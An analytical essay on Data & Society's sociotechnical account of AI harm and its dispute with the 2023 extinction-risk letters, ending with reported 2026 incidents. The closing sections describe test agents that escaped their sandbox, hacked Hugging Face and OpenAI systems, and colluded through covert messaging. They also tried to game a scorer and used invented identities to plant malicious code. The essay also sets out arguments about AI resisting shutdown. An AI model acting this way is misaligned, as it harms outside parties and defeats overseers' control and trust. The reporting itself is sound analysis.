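# Data & Society's Sociotechnical View of AI and Its Critique of Existential-Risk Narratives

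## The institute and its sociotechnical account of AI harm

Data & Society is a nonprofit research institute that studies the social effects of data, automation and AI. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd founded it in New York in 2013. Its staff argue that AI's harms come from how the technology interacts with its social setting, and that policy should first address the harms AI systems already cause, such as wrongful arrests, denied benefits, biased treatment and workplace surveillance. Several of them therefore objected to the 2023 open letters that warned of human extinction from AI.

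A few terms are central to the dispute. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI, though many people use the term only for work on severe risks from advanced systems. AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, rights, accountability and power in existing AI systems.

The institute's researchers favour fieldwork with the people who live and work with a technology, and its policy staff turn the findings into briefs, testimony and public events. In its *Annual Report* on 2025, Data & Society also states a goal of "shifting power" from the technology industry to communities. This political aim is compatible with sound empirical work, but it is relevant when the institute's researchers present their approach as a method of observation.

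Data & Society gets all of its money from charitable donors. Microsoft made the founding gift and gave its last grant in 2017, according to the institute's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). boyd still worked at Microsoft Research when the statement came out. The institute has had a written gift policy since January 2020. Donors may stay anonymous to the public but not to the institute, which refuses money from donors whose conduct conflicts with its values. Recent supporters include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Open Society Foundations, the US National Science Foundation and a university ethics laboratory with IBM in its name.

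Data & Society named Janet Haven executive director in September 2017. Haven had spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations. According to the institute's profile, Haven also served on the US government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2022 to 2025. Data & Society hired Brian J. Chen, a lawyer, as policy director in February 2023, partly to make sociotechnical research a tool for changing policy. Jacob Metcalf was a senior researcher and Jenna Burrell was the director of research, but their profiles now list them as affiliates.

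### What "sociotechnical" means

Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024) gives the institute's fullest definition of a sociotechnical perspective, which it describes as "viewing society and technology together as one coherent system". They distinguish this from the truism that technology affects society, which treats the two as separate things that sometimes interact. They argue that what a system does in practice depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social convention and power as well as its design. Technical analysts still need to test whether the code works and runs reliably in the laboratory, while sociotechnical analysts study what happens once people start using it.

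The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. According to Chen and Metcalf, British miners had traditionally worked in small, stable teams, each mining its own small tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it brought out. A team could see at once how well it had done, and teams competed. Then came large machines that needed many men at a time. Managers now measured output across a big, anonymous workforce, and miners lost the roles they had held in their teams. Output per worker should have risen substantially, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London interviewed and observed the miners. They concluded that nobody could fix the machinery's performance without also repairing the social order it had broken up, and they called the machinery and the social order together a "socio-technical system".

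Chen and Metcalf describe a mine owner who came to Tavistock as a client, but the source they cite, Trist's *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), gives a different account. Trist recalled that the state had just nationalised the industry and that the research team was unwelcome at the coal face. Ken Bamforth, a trainee on the team and a former miner, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam had already solved the problem. They had formed self-managing groups that swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision, and output was high while absence and accidents were low. The miners had proposed the staffing themselves, with their union's support. According to Trist, the regional coal board then stopped the research because it feared the shift in power that would follow if such groups spread. Trist's version probably supports the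 institute's argument better than theirs, since in it the people working with the machines understood the system before the experts did.

Scholars of science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies produce knowledge and machines, later took up the term and dropped the hyphen. Wiebe Bijker used it to explain why some early bicycle designs survived and others died out. He found that ideas about how women should travel had a large influence. Sheila Jasanoff wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", visions of a good technological future that nations use to organise their policy. Most Data & Society researchers trained in this second tradition. The Tavistock researchers wanted to find the best match between a workforce and its equipment and could check whether they had found it, whereas a historian of the bicycle explains an outcome that is already known.

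Chen and Metcalf call the sociotechnical approach "an empirical method to observe how technologies operate in a broader context" and deny that "sociotechnical" is a stand-in for "ethical" or "good". They insist on this partly because officials often leave the term undefined, some technologists use it to label whatever they regard as somebody else's problem, and opponents in the AI culture war treat it as a code word for concern about discrimination. Another reason, which they leave mostly implicit, is that an investigator who follows an empirical method has to be able to report that a system works well.

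Chen and Metcalf conclude that if harm arises from the whole arrangement, a developer's job does not end with handing over a sound model, and the organisation that installs it and the regulator who permits it must answer for how it fits into people's lives. This is plausible, but they move rather quickly from a causal claim to a moral one, which observation alone cannot establish. A researcher can show that a hospital tool depends on nurses' extra work without showing who ought to pay for that work.

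### Three questions and their cases

The method consists of three questions for policymakers. The first is what systems surround the technology. Chen and Metcalf illustrate it with Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program that helps clinicians at Duke University Hospital identify and treat sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the program for Data & Society in 2020. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic skill of physicians, but in practice nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output. The tool altered workflows and upset hierarchies, and the staff had to invent new ways of communicating to compensate, which Elish and Watkins call repair. A purely technical evaluation would measure how accurately the model flags sepsis but miss that a correct alert helps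 nobody until a person with the time and standing acts on it. A hospital relying on such an evaluation might train only its physicians.

Asking what problem a technology can actually solve is a way to challenge technosolutionism, the belief that introducing or improving technology can solve social problems. In 2016 Congress required home health aides whose wages come from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use electronic visit verification, an app that tracks their location and makes them log their activities. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste and asked for a "minimally burdensome" system, but federal guidance was scant and states chose intrusive designs. The app suited centrally managed work made up of discrete tasks, but much of an aide's work can't easily be divided that way. Aides reported feeling watched and, in some cases, criminalised.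 Engineers could certify the location tracking as accurate and the logs as complete without noticing any of this. Chen and Metcalf claim that the app has had the opposite of its intended effect on care, and their evidence is the experience of workers. They give no figures for fraud or for patients' health, so the case shows the burden on aides but not the size of any benefit.

A sociotechnical evaluation examines the power inequalities involved in building an AI system. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter that would stop GPT-3, an early language model, from producing toxic text. It contracted with an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and racist hatred. A technical evaluation would measure how much toxic output the filter catches, and by that measure more labelled examples are better. It would not show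 that protecting users meant exposing workers to this material in a country where they had little legal or economic leverage.

*Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, a companion sheet by Chen and Metcalf, attaches policies to each question. They want continuing evaluation of systems in use alongside technical audits, an end to AI uses that cannot be shown to work in practice, a right of appeal to a human, and more say for workers over workplace technology. They would also ban AI from sectors where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", such as public benefits decisions and the criminal legal system. This ban is hard to derive from an empirical method. If no finding about a benefits system could change the verdict, the verdict rests on a view about rights or dignity, which may be a good view but needs its own defence.

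In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* (2024), Oduro and Kneese recommend that US agencies hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also demanding technical credentials, that these experts help write the standards for AI assessment, and that agencies require vendors to carry out sociotechnical evaluations before winning contracts. Their best example concerns two crashes of self-driving cars during public testing. Federal investigators found that the cars had appropriate safety features, but that the human operators seldom used them or used them hesitantly. Oduro and Kneese also say that early research shows significantly better outcomes when developers integrate sociotechnical approaches. They cite a conceptual essay and two books, one on search engines and one on the surveillance of truck drivers, which are weak evidence for a claim about how often these approaches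 work.

### Five traps for designers of fair algorithms

A more exact version of the argument appeared five years before the explainer. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, addressed computer scientists who try to build fairness into machine learning. Two of the five authors worked at Data & Society; another, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, now sits on its board. Their central claim is that fairness is a property of courts, employers and other social systems, and that a piece of software is only one component of such a system. Computer scientists habitually abstract, meaning that they describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. When they do this with fairness they can fall into five traps:

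- The framing trap: modelling only part of the system in which fairness has to hold.
- The portability trap: moving a tool built for one social setting, such as hiring, into another, such as bail decisions, where its assumptions may fail.
- The formalism trap: treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of fairness, which people also settle through legal procedure, context and political argument.
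- The ripple effect trap: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already there.
- The solutionism trap: never considering that the best remedy may involve no technology at all.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" illustrates the framing trap with a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. A vendor may guarantee that the score's thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit, but the judge makes the decision. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 percent of defendants in each of two groups, a disparity of zero. The judge accepts every recommendation for the first group and overrides a quarter of the release recommendations for the second. The court then releases 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second. The tool still meets the guarantee, which covers its scores but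 not the judge's decisions about whom to detain.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. For pretrial detention, they recommend that researchers compare a risk score with the existing human process and with policies that would make the score unnecessary, such as presumptive release for people facing nonviolent charges.

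### Prediction or redescription

This kind of account may fairly be suspected of explaining every failure after the fact. In all three of their cases, Chen and Metcalf examine in retrospect systems already in use, and none of the cases includes a forecast recorded beforehand. Selbst and colleagues write that judges might defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or might resist it as a private company's intrusion. Both responses are believable, but an account that fits either one does not yet predict which will occur.

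The Tavistock researchers did better than this. They hypothesised that self-managing "composite" teams suited mechanised mining better than the conventional division into single tasks. Coal officials had told them such teams could not work on the long coal faces then standard in the industry. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised extract from a 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two long faces that used the same cutting technology in the same seam at neighbouring pits. The conventional face had 38 men in 14 separately paid groups, while the 41 men on the composite face shared one pay packet equally and rotated through tasks and shifts.

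| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Coal per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as share of estimated potential, after adjustment | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Share of cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |

The adjusted figure is more reliable because the composite face had thicker coal and the conventional one suffered more from poor haulage. Trist and colleagues concede that a single pair of faces can show the direction of the effect but not its size. They also compared two composite faces in one pit that differed mainly in how freely the men rotated between jobs. The team that kept closer to fixed jobs extracted 2 to 3 percentage points less of the available coal, and its single-day absences doubled when the work became heavier, while the other team's barely changed. The results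 varied with the amount of rotation, which makes them difficult to dismiss as hindsight.

The same programme of research also shows the limits of such foresight. In the 1970s Trist and others set up a self-managing section in an American coal mine. It did well on productivity and safety, but the attempt to extend the scheme to the whole mine failed because miners outside the section resented the privileges of those inside it and the issue split the union. Neither the joint committee of managers and unionists nor the researchers foresaw this. They had predicted how the groups would perform but missed the politics around them, which is the subject of Chen and Metcalf's third question.

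For AI, the nearest equivalent to the mining comparison is the pilot study that Selbst and colleagues recommend before full deployment, to learn such things as whether judges follow the scores. They also point to repeated findings that established groups use new technology to reinforce their position and that people change their behaviour when they know a system is measuring them. An evaluator can use these findings to decide what to look for, but can rarely predict from them how large the effect will be or which of two opposite reactions will prevail. General-purpose models make the task harder still because, as Oduro and Kneese acknowledge, older assessment methods assumed a specific use and a known set of affected people. The account is best regarded as a good source of hypotheses about well-defined settings, of which only a modest number have been confirmed.

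The definition doesn't exclude existential risk, though critics and supporters might assume it does. Chen and Metcalf include "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity" in their opening list of AI's possible harms. They say sociotechnical analysis is "particularly relevant to deployment", when systems meet people outside research and development. In a footnote, they concede that scholars in their own field would also call a system sociotechnical inside the laboratory, but they defend the distinction as useful for regulation. Their Kenyan case fits this distinction poorly, because those workers came to harm while OpenAI was still assembling its training data. If analysts should look for injuries to data labellers before deployment, they should also look for dangers that arise while a company trains and tests a model.

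## The objection to the 2023 extinction-risk letters

In the spring of 2023, two short documents brought the idea that AI might destroy humanity into mainstream politics. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. The letter's warnings range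 from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", but the word "extinction" does not appear.

The letter had more than 1,100 signatories at its release, according to Fortune (2023), including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The online count later reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted in an FAQ that people had maliciously added false names before the launch, and noted that not all the real signatories fully agreed with the text.

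On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei); the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the writers of several standard textbooks; and professors from Chinese universities. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement proposes no policy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message.

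### Burrell's reply

Jenna Burrell, then Data & Society's director of research, answered a week later on the website Tech Policy Press. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023) starts from a book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell about "ubiquitous computing", the project of embedding sensors and small computers in everyday surroundings. Dourish and Bell noticed that technologists fixate on a "proximate future" that is always about to arrive. They argue that this habit distracts people from the present and absolves technologists of responsibility for it. Burrell adds that some version of that future has now arrived. Her own home has a washing machine with wifi and a speaker that keeps the shopping list, but there are still chores to do, and technologists are now focused on a new future.

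Burrell regards the extinction warnings as a dark version of the same habit. She argues that they create urgency without risking refutation, because nobody can disprove a catastrophe that has not happened yet. She also thinks they suit people with money in AI. Altman signed while the European Union was preparing rules on privacy, copyright and police uses of AI, and he had recently suggested that such rules might drive OpenAI out of Europe. Burrell adds that technologists' earlier forecasts have failed, and that the statement draws attention away from racial bias in facial recognition, privacy violations and the exploitation of the workers who help build AI systems.

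She compares the signatories to the Wizard of Oz, who told visitors to ignore the man behind the curtain. By attributing the power to the machine, they draw attention away from the wealth and power they themselves stand to gain. The op-ed connects here with the sociotechnical account, which holds that what a system does depends on the people and institutions around it. On that account, a warning about "AI" that leaves out its owners omits part of the cause.

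danah boyd, the institute's founder, took a similar line that spring. O'Reilly's *Pause AI?*, a commentary on the March letter, quotes boyd as calling the obsession with AI "a strategic distraction". In a post on automation that *AI and work socialisation* excerpts, boyd was unworried by "the coming dawn of the Terminator" but feared that people would use AI against their own workforces for the sake of efficiency. By January 2024 boyd, in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), allowed that both the best and the worst scenarios could happen, and objected to the fervour on both sides. Burrell and boyd wrote under their own names, and neither text is a statement of the institute's position.

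### Untestable claims and failed forecasts

"Something not-quite-yet realized cannot be disproven," Burrell writes. That is true of every forecast, including one about next winter's flu, so it is not a reason to doubt this one in particular. A forecast that can't be tested yet is different from a claim that no observation could ever weaken, but the May statement is closer to the second than it had to be. It gives no date, probability or mechanism, and someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who put it at one in two. Burrell is right that hardly any event could prove its signatories wrong. But the statement is a recommendation, and the case for it rests on arguments made elsewhere.

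Some of those arguments can be checked. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual chain of reasoning:

1. People cannot fully specify what they want an AI system to do.
2. A system pursuing almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal.
3. AI systems may learn to improve themselves, so that their abilities grow very quickly.
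4. Developers who discover a mistake and try to shut down or alter the system may therefore meet resistance.
5. A system far more capable than people could defeat their attempts to regain control.

Researchers can look for the first, second and fourth of these in existing models and measure how much AI contributes to its own development. The fifth is the most important part of the extinction claim, but researchers cannot test it until such a system exists, and confirming the earlier steps would not establish it.

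One intermediate prediction has already been tested. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that GPT-4 had a limited ability to make and carry out complex plans, but that later models might not be so limited. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) notes that in July 2026 swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems. If models had stayed poor at long tasks, Russell's worry would have lost much of its force. The hack is good evidence of what AI agents can do, but rather weak evidence about extinction.

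Burrell complains that technologists' forecasts have failed and also that they are unfalsifiable. These complaints fit together awkwardly, since a forecast that has failed was testable. They work better as a single charge that technologists make predictions, miss, and then push the date back. Supporting that charge would take a count of hits and misses, and Burrell offers two misses. Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, but by 2023 there was a serious shortage of them. Musk said that self-driving cars would soon surpass and replace human drivers, but a whistleblower's leak then showed persistent safety problems at Tesla. Both are forecasts of fast progress that Burrell picked because they failed. She does not count the confident predictions that AI would never manage some task, many of which have also failed.

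The examples are also less alike than they look. Hinton's original claim, in 2016, was that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Whether hospitals then employ fewer radiologists is a separate question that depends on liability, demand for scans and the rest of a radiologist's job. Under Chen and Metcalf's sociotechnical approach, one would expect this kind of gap between a model's accuracy and its effect on a workplace. Waymo has since carried paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so part of the forecast about cars came true, though late and at a different company.

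Lateness also matters less for a warning than for a sales promise. A danger that arrives ten years late still does its damage, although people will have had longer to prepare. The missed predictions Burrell records are a good reason to distrust short timetables, but a much weaker reason to think the event will never come. Some recent warnings do have dates. Barrett mentions a former Anthropic employee who claimed in September 2026 that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030, but an uneventful 2030 would not disprove the claim that they "could".

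### Crowding out present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of Burrell's charge of distraction. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

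If the warnings distract people, those who read the extinction headlines should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the estimated effect of the headlines on these ratings. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, after correcting for multiple hypotheses. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
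|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative, but only one of the six is statistically reliable. The one negative estimate is for the rating of impact in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. That drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The extinction headlines did, as intended, raise the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI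 was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which the table supports. Ratings are also a lenient test, because a participant can give both kinds of risk a nine out of ten, whereas legislative committees and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them. The experiments measured the effect of one brief exposure, but Burrell was writing about a news cycle that went on for weeks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, likewise counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

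The evidence is thinner on those institutional questions. Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future systems. They find little support for any of them. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They add that online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organisations in the field kept their funding. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased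 AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years.

One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March letter. The paper's examples are accurate but selective, and they show that attention to present harms continued, but not how much there would have been without the letters. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so an award in August 2023 may reflect a decision made before the letters. The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 suggests that present harms did lose attention, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with severe dangers from advanced systems. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global problems. That may be so, but a summit has a limited number of sessions, and using them for these dangers is the kind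 of displacement Burrell had in mind.

The philosopher Huw Price asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. The letters give this reply some support. The March letter's proposals include auditing, liability and watermarking, which all bear on present harms, and its first reference is a well-known paper by critics of large language models. In a press release, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address the harms people already feel. But such a sentence is easy to include in a press release, and the 22-word statement that newspapers printed has nothing like it.

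Extinction may also compete less for public attention than Burrell feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They work in advocacy and communications and have an interest in what persuades people, but their result agrees with the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. On present evidence, extinction warnings do not distract the public from AI's current harms, and the claim that they distract governments remains unproven.

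### Whose interests the warnings serve

People can give a true warning for selfish reasons, so Altman's motives cannot settle whether AI might cause extinction. But they do affect how far outsiders should rely on his word, especially about unreleased systems they cannot inspect. This reason for caution hardly applies to the professors who signed, and it doesn't apply to Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 mainly to criticise the industry freely.

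Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the March letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost nobody had expected a pause. Some wanted to make it easier for companies to justify caution, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, unemployment and the concentration of power, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents don't seem to have signed to protect their investments. Their answers also weaken the letter as evidence of expert opinion, because signing it plainly did not mean that someone believed AI threatened humanity's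 survival.

Executives do not obviously gain by calling their own products deadly. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that alarming the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, accepts the contrast with tobacco but sees it as a new strategy. He argues that by warning of future catastrophe, executives make current harms seem small and present themselves as the only people able to control the technology. As evidence, he cites a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. She later pressed to weaken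 much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril does not show that the warning caused the change of policy, and European governments had other reasons to regulate AI companies lightly.

The dispute returned on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, summarises its three proposals: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress among democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Four days later, Barrett called such warnings a "misdirection play" by executives who are reluctant to regulate themselves and want to hold off government oversight. Barrett argues that if Amodei believes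 AI is moving too fast, Anthropic should slow its own work without waiting for a global agreement that may never come.

Barrett's objection differs from Burrell's in that he takes the danger seriously enough to want Congress to act, and he regards rules on present misuse as preparation for more drastic measures. He objects that executives describe a danger they are creating as though they were bystanders. Amodei's partial answer is that a company slowing down alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. This is plausible, but it is also convenient and would excuse almost any pace of development.

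David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, also told the companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them. But Hendrix quotes him accusing them of wanting to form a cartel and to replace product liability with a regulatory approval process. Barrett suspects the executives of trying to escape regulation, while Sacks suspects them of seeking it. Both could be right if the executives want some rules and hope to avoid others. Still, the two critics infer nearly opposite aims from one essay, which suggests that it is easy to read motives into whatever an executive does.

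In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, though they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter is of limited use against the motive argument, because Amodei and other senior figures signed it alongside lower-level staff, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The former Anthropic employee who warned about 2030 is a better witness on this point, because someone who has left a company has less reason to protect its strategy. Leaving shows that the employee was sincere, but it doesn't show that the warning was accurate.

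Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators is easier to judge than his motives, since Hendrix reports that Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Sacks already disputes the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saying it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Outsiders can investigate that charge by finding out who pays the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish findings that embarrass the company.

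## The case for governing present harms first

On 6 December 2023 Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, took the institute's argument to a US Senate forum on AI risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, made three claims:

1. AI policy should rest on evidence, and the evidence concerns harms that people suffer now.
2. Laws against those harms would also help protect people from future ones.
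3. Alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers intend, leaves open whose purposes the system serves.

As evidence of present harm, Haven points to lost economic opportunity for workers, racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. Like Burrell, whom she cites, she calls hypothetical threats unfalsifiable. She places two scenarios in "the realm of thought experiments": a sentient superintelligence that people cannot control, and a hugely powerful machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. She concedes that a doomsday scenario is a risk that policymakers should take into account, but she objects to their focusing on it "exclusively, or even primarily".

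This position is more moderate than the phrase "thought experiments" suggests, and many people who fear extinction could accept it. The remaining dispute is over how much attention severe risks should get, and Haven offers no way to work that out.

Haven argues that politicians of the last century were right to guard against a nuclear apocalypse because they had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons do to people, societies and the planet. As she says, no equivalent evidence exists for AI, but much of the nuclear evidence came from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Waiting for that kind of evidence means accepting a first disaster, which is a poor rule when the feared disaster might cause human extinction. Politicians had also never seen a nuclear apocalypse, and inferred what thousands of bombs would do from what two had done. The comparison therefore supports a weaker test than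 Haven's, which is whether smaller events resembling the feared one have occurred.

### The argument in Washington

Data & Society made the same case in March 2024 in a joint letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, about the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Other signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Mozilla and Public Citizen. According to Data & Society's summary, they wanted the institute to keep a broad view of safety that covers all algorithmic harms, and they warned NIST not to compromise its scientific integrity for the sake of speculative harms. They also asked for evidence-based methods of identifying, measuring and reducing harm. Those methods do not inherently favour present harms, because a government laboratory can also apply them to a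 model's hacking ability, arguably more easily than to a benefits algorithm's effect on a town.

In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation. In *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Chen (2024) objected that the roadmap located risk in the capabilities of AI systems, as indicated by technical specifications such as the amount of computation. He accepted the tests the senators proposed but objected to what they left out. He argued that ordinary technologies can do the same harm as the most advanced ones. He also accused the senators of accepting the industry's promises about medicine while paying little attention to the healthcare workers who have to make new tools work.

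Chen is right about present harms, since the app that tracks home health aides would fall far below any computing-power threshold. But legislators who fear severe harm use such thresholds to identify models that can do things no earlier model could, and we can't judge what those models can do from a visit-tracking app.

### AI agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran large numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, on a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses in public products, in order to measure their maximum ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million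 AI models.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways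 to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The researchers also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in.

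The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on its premises, and the company could remove non-public information from what they published. They did not examine the break-in at OpenAI or how the company conducted its own investigation. Their evidence of what the agents did is therefore strong, but their evidence of managers' actions is limited and comes mainly from OpenAI.

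Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic's agents hacked four outside companies and Meta's hacked one, according to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). Google disclosed that agents running on its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during tests (Reboot Democracy, *The Halitosis of Our Times*). Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes two more cases. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some posed as its administrator. In the other, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project.

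### Loss of control or human error

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* bluntly states the first reading of the Hugging Face case, that OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked a partner, and the company did not notice for several days. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the agents were in some sense doing as they were told, but still regards the case as a misaligned AI going rogue. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in a discussion published by AIhub (2026), accepts the word "rogue" in a modest sense. He compares the agents to a program that damages a user's files before the user can stop it, a comparison that requires no assumption about minds.

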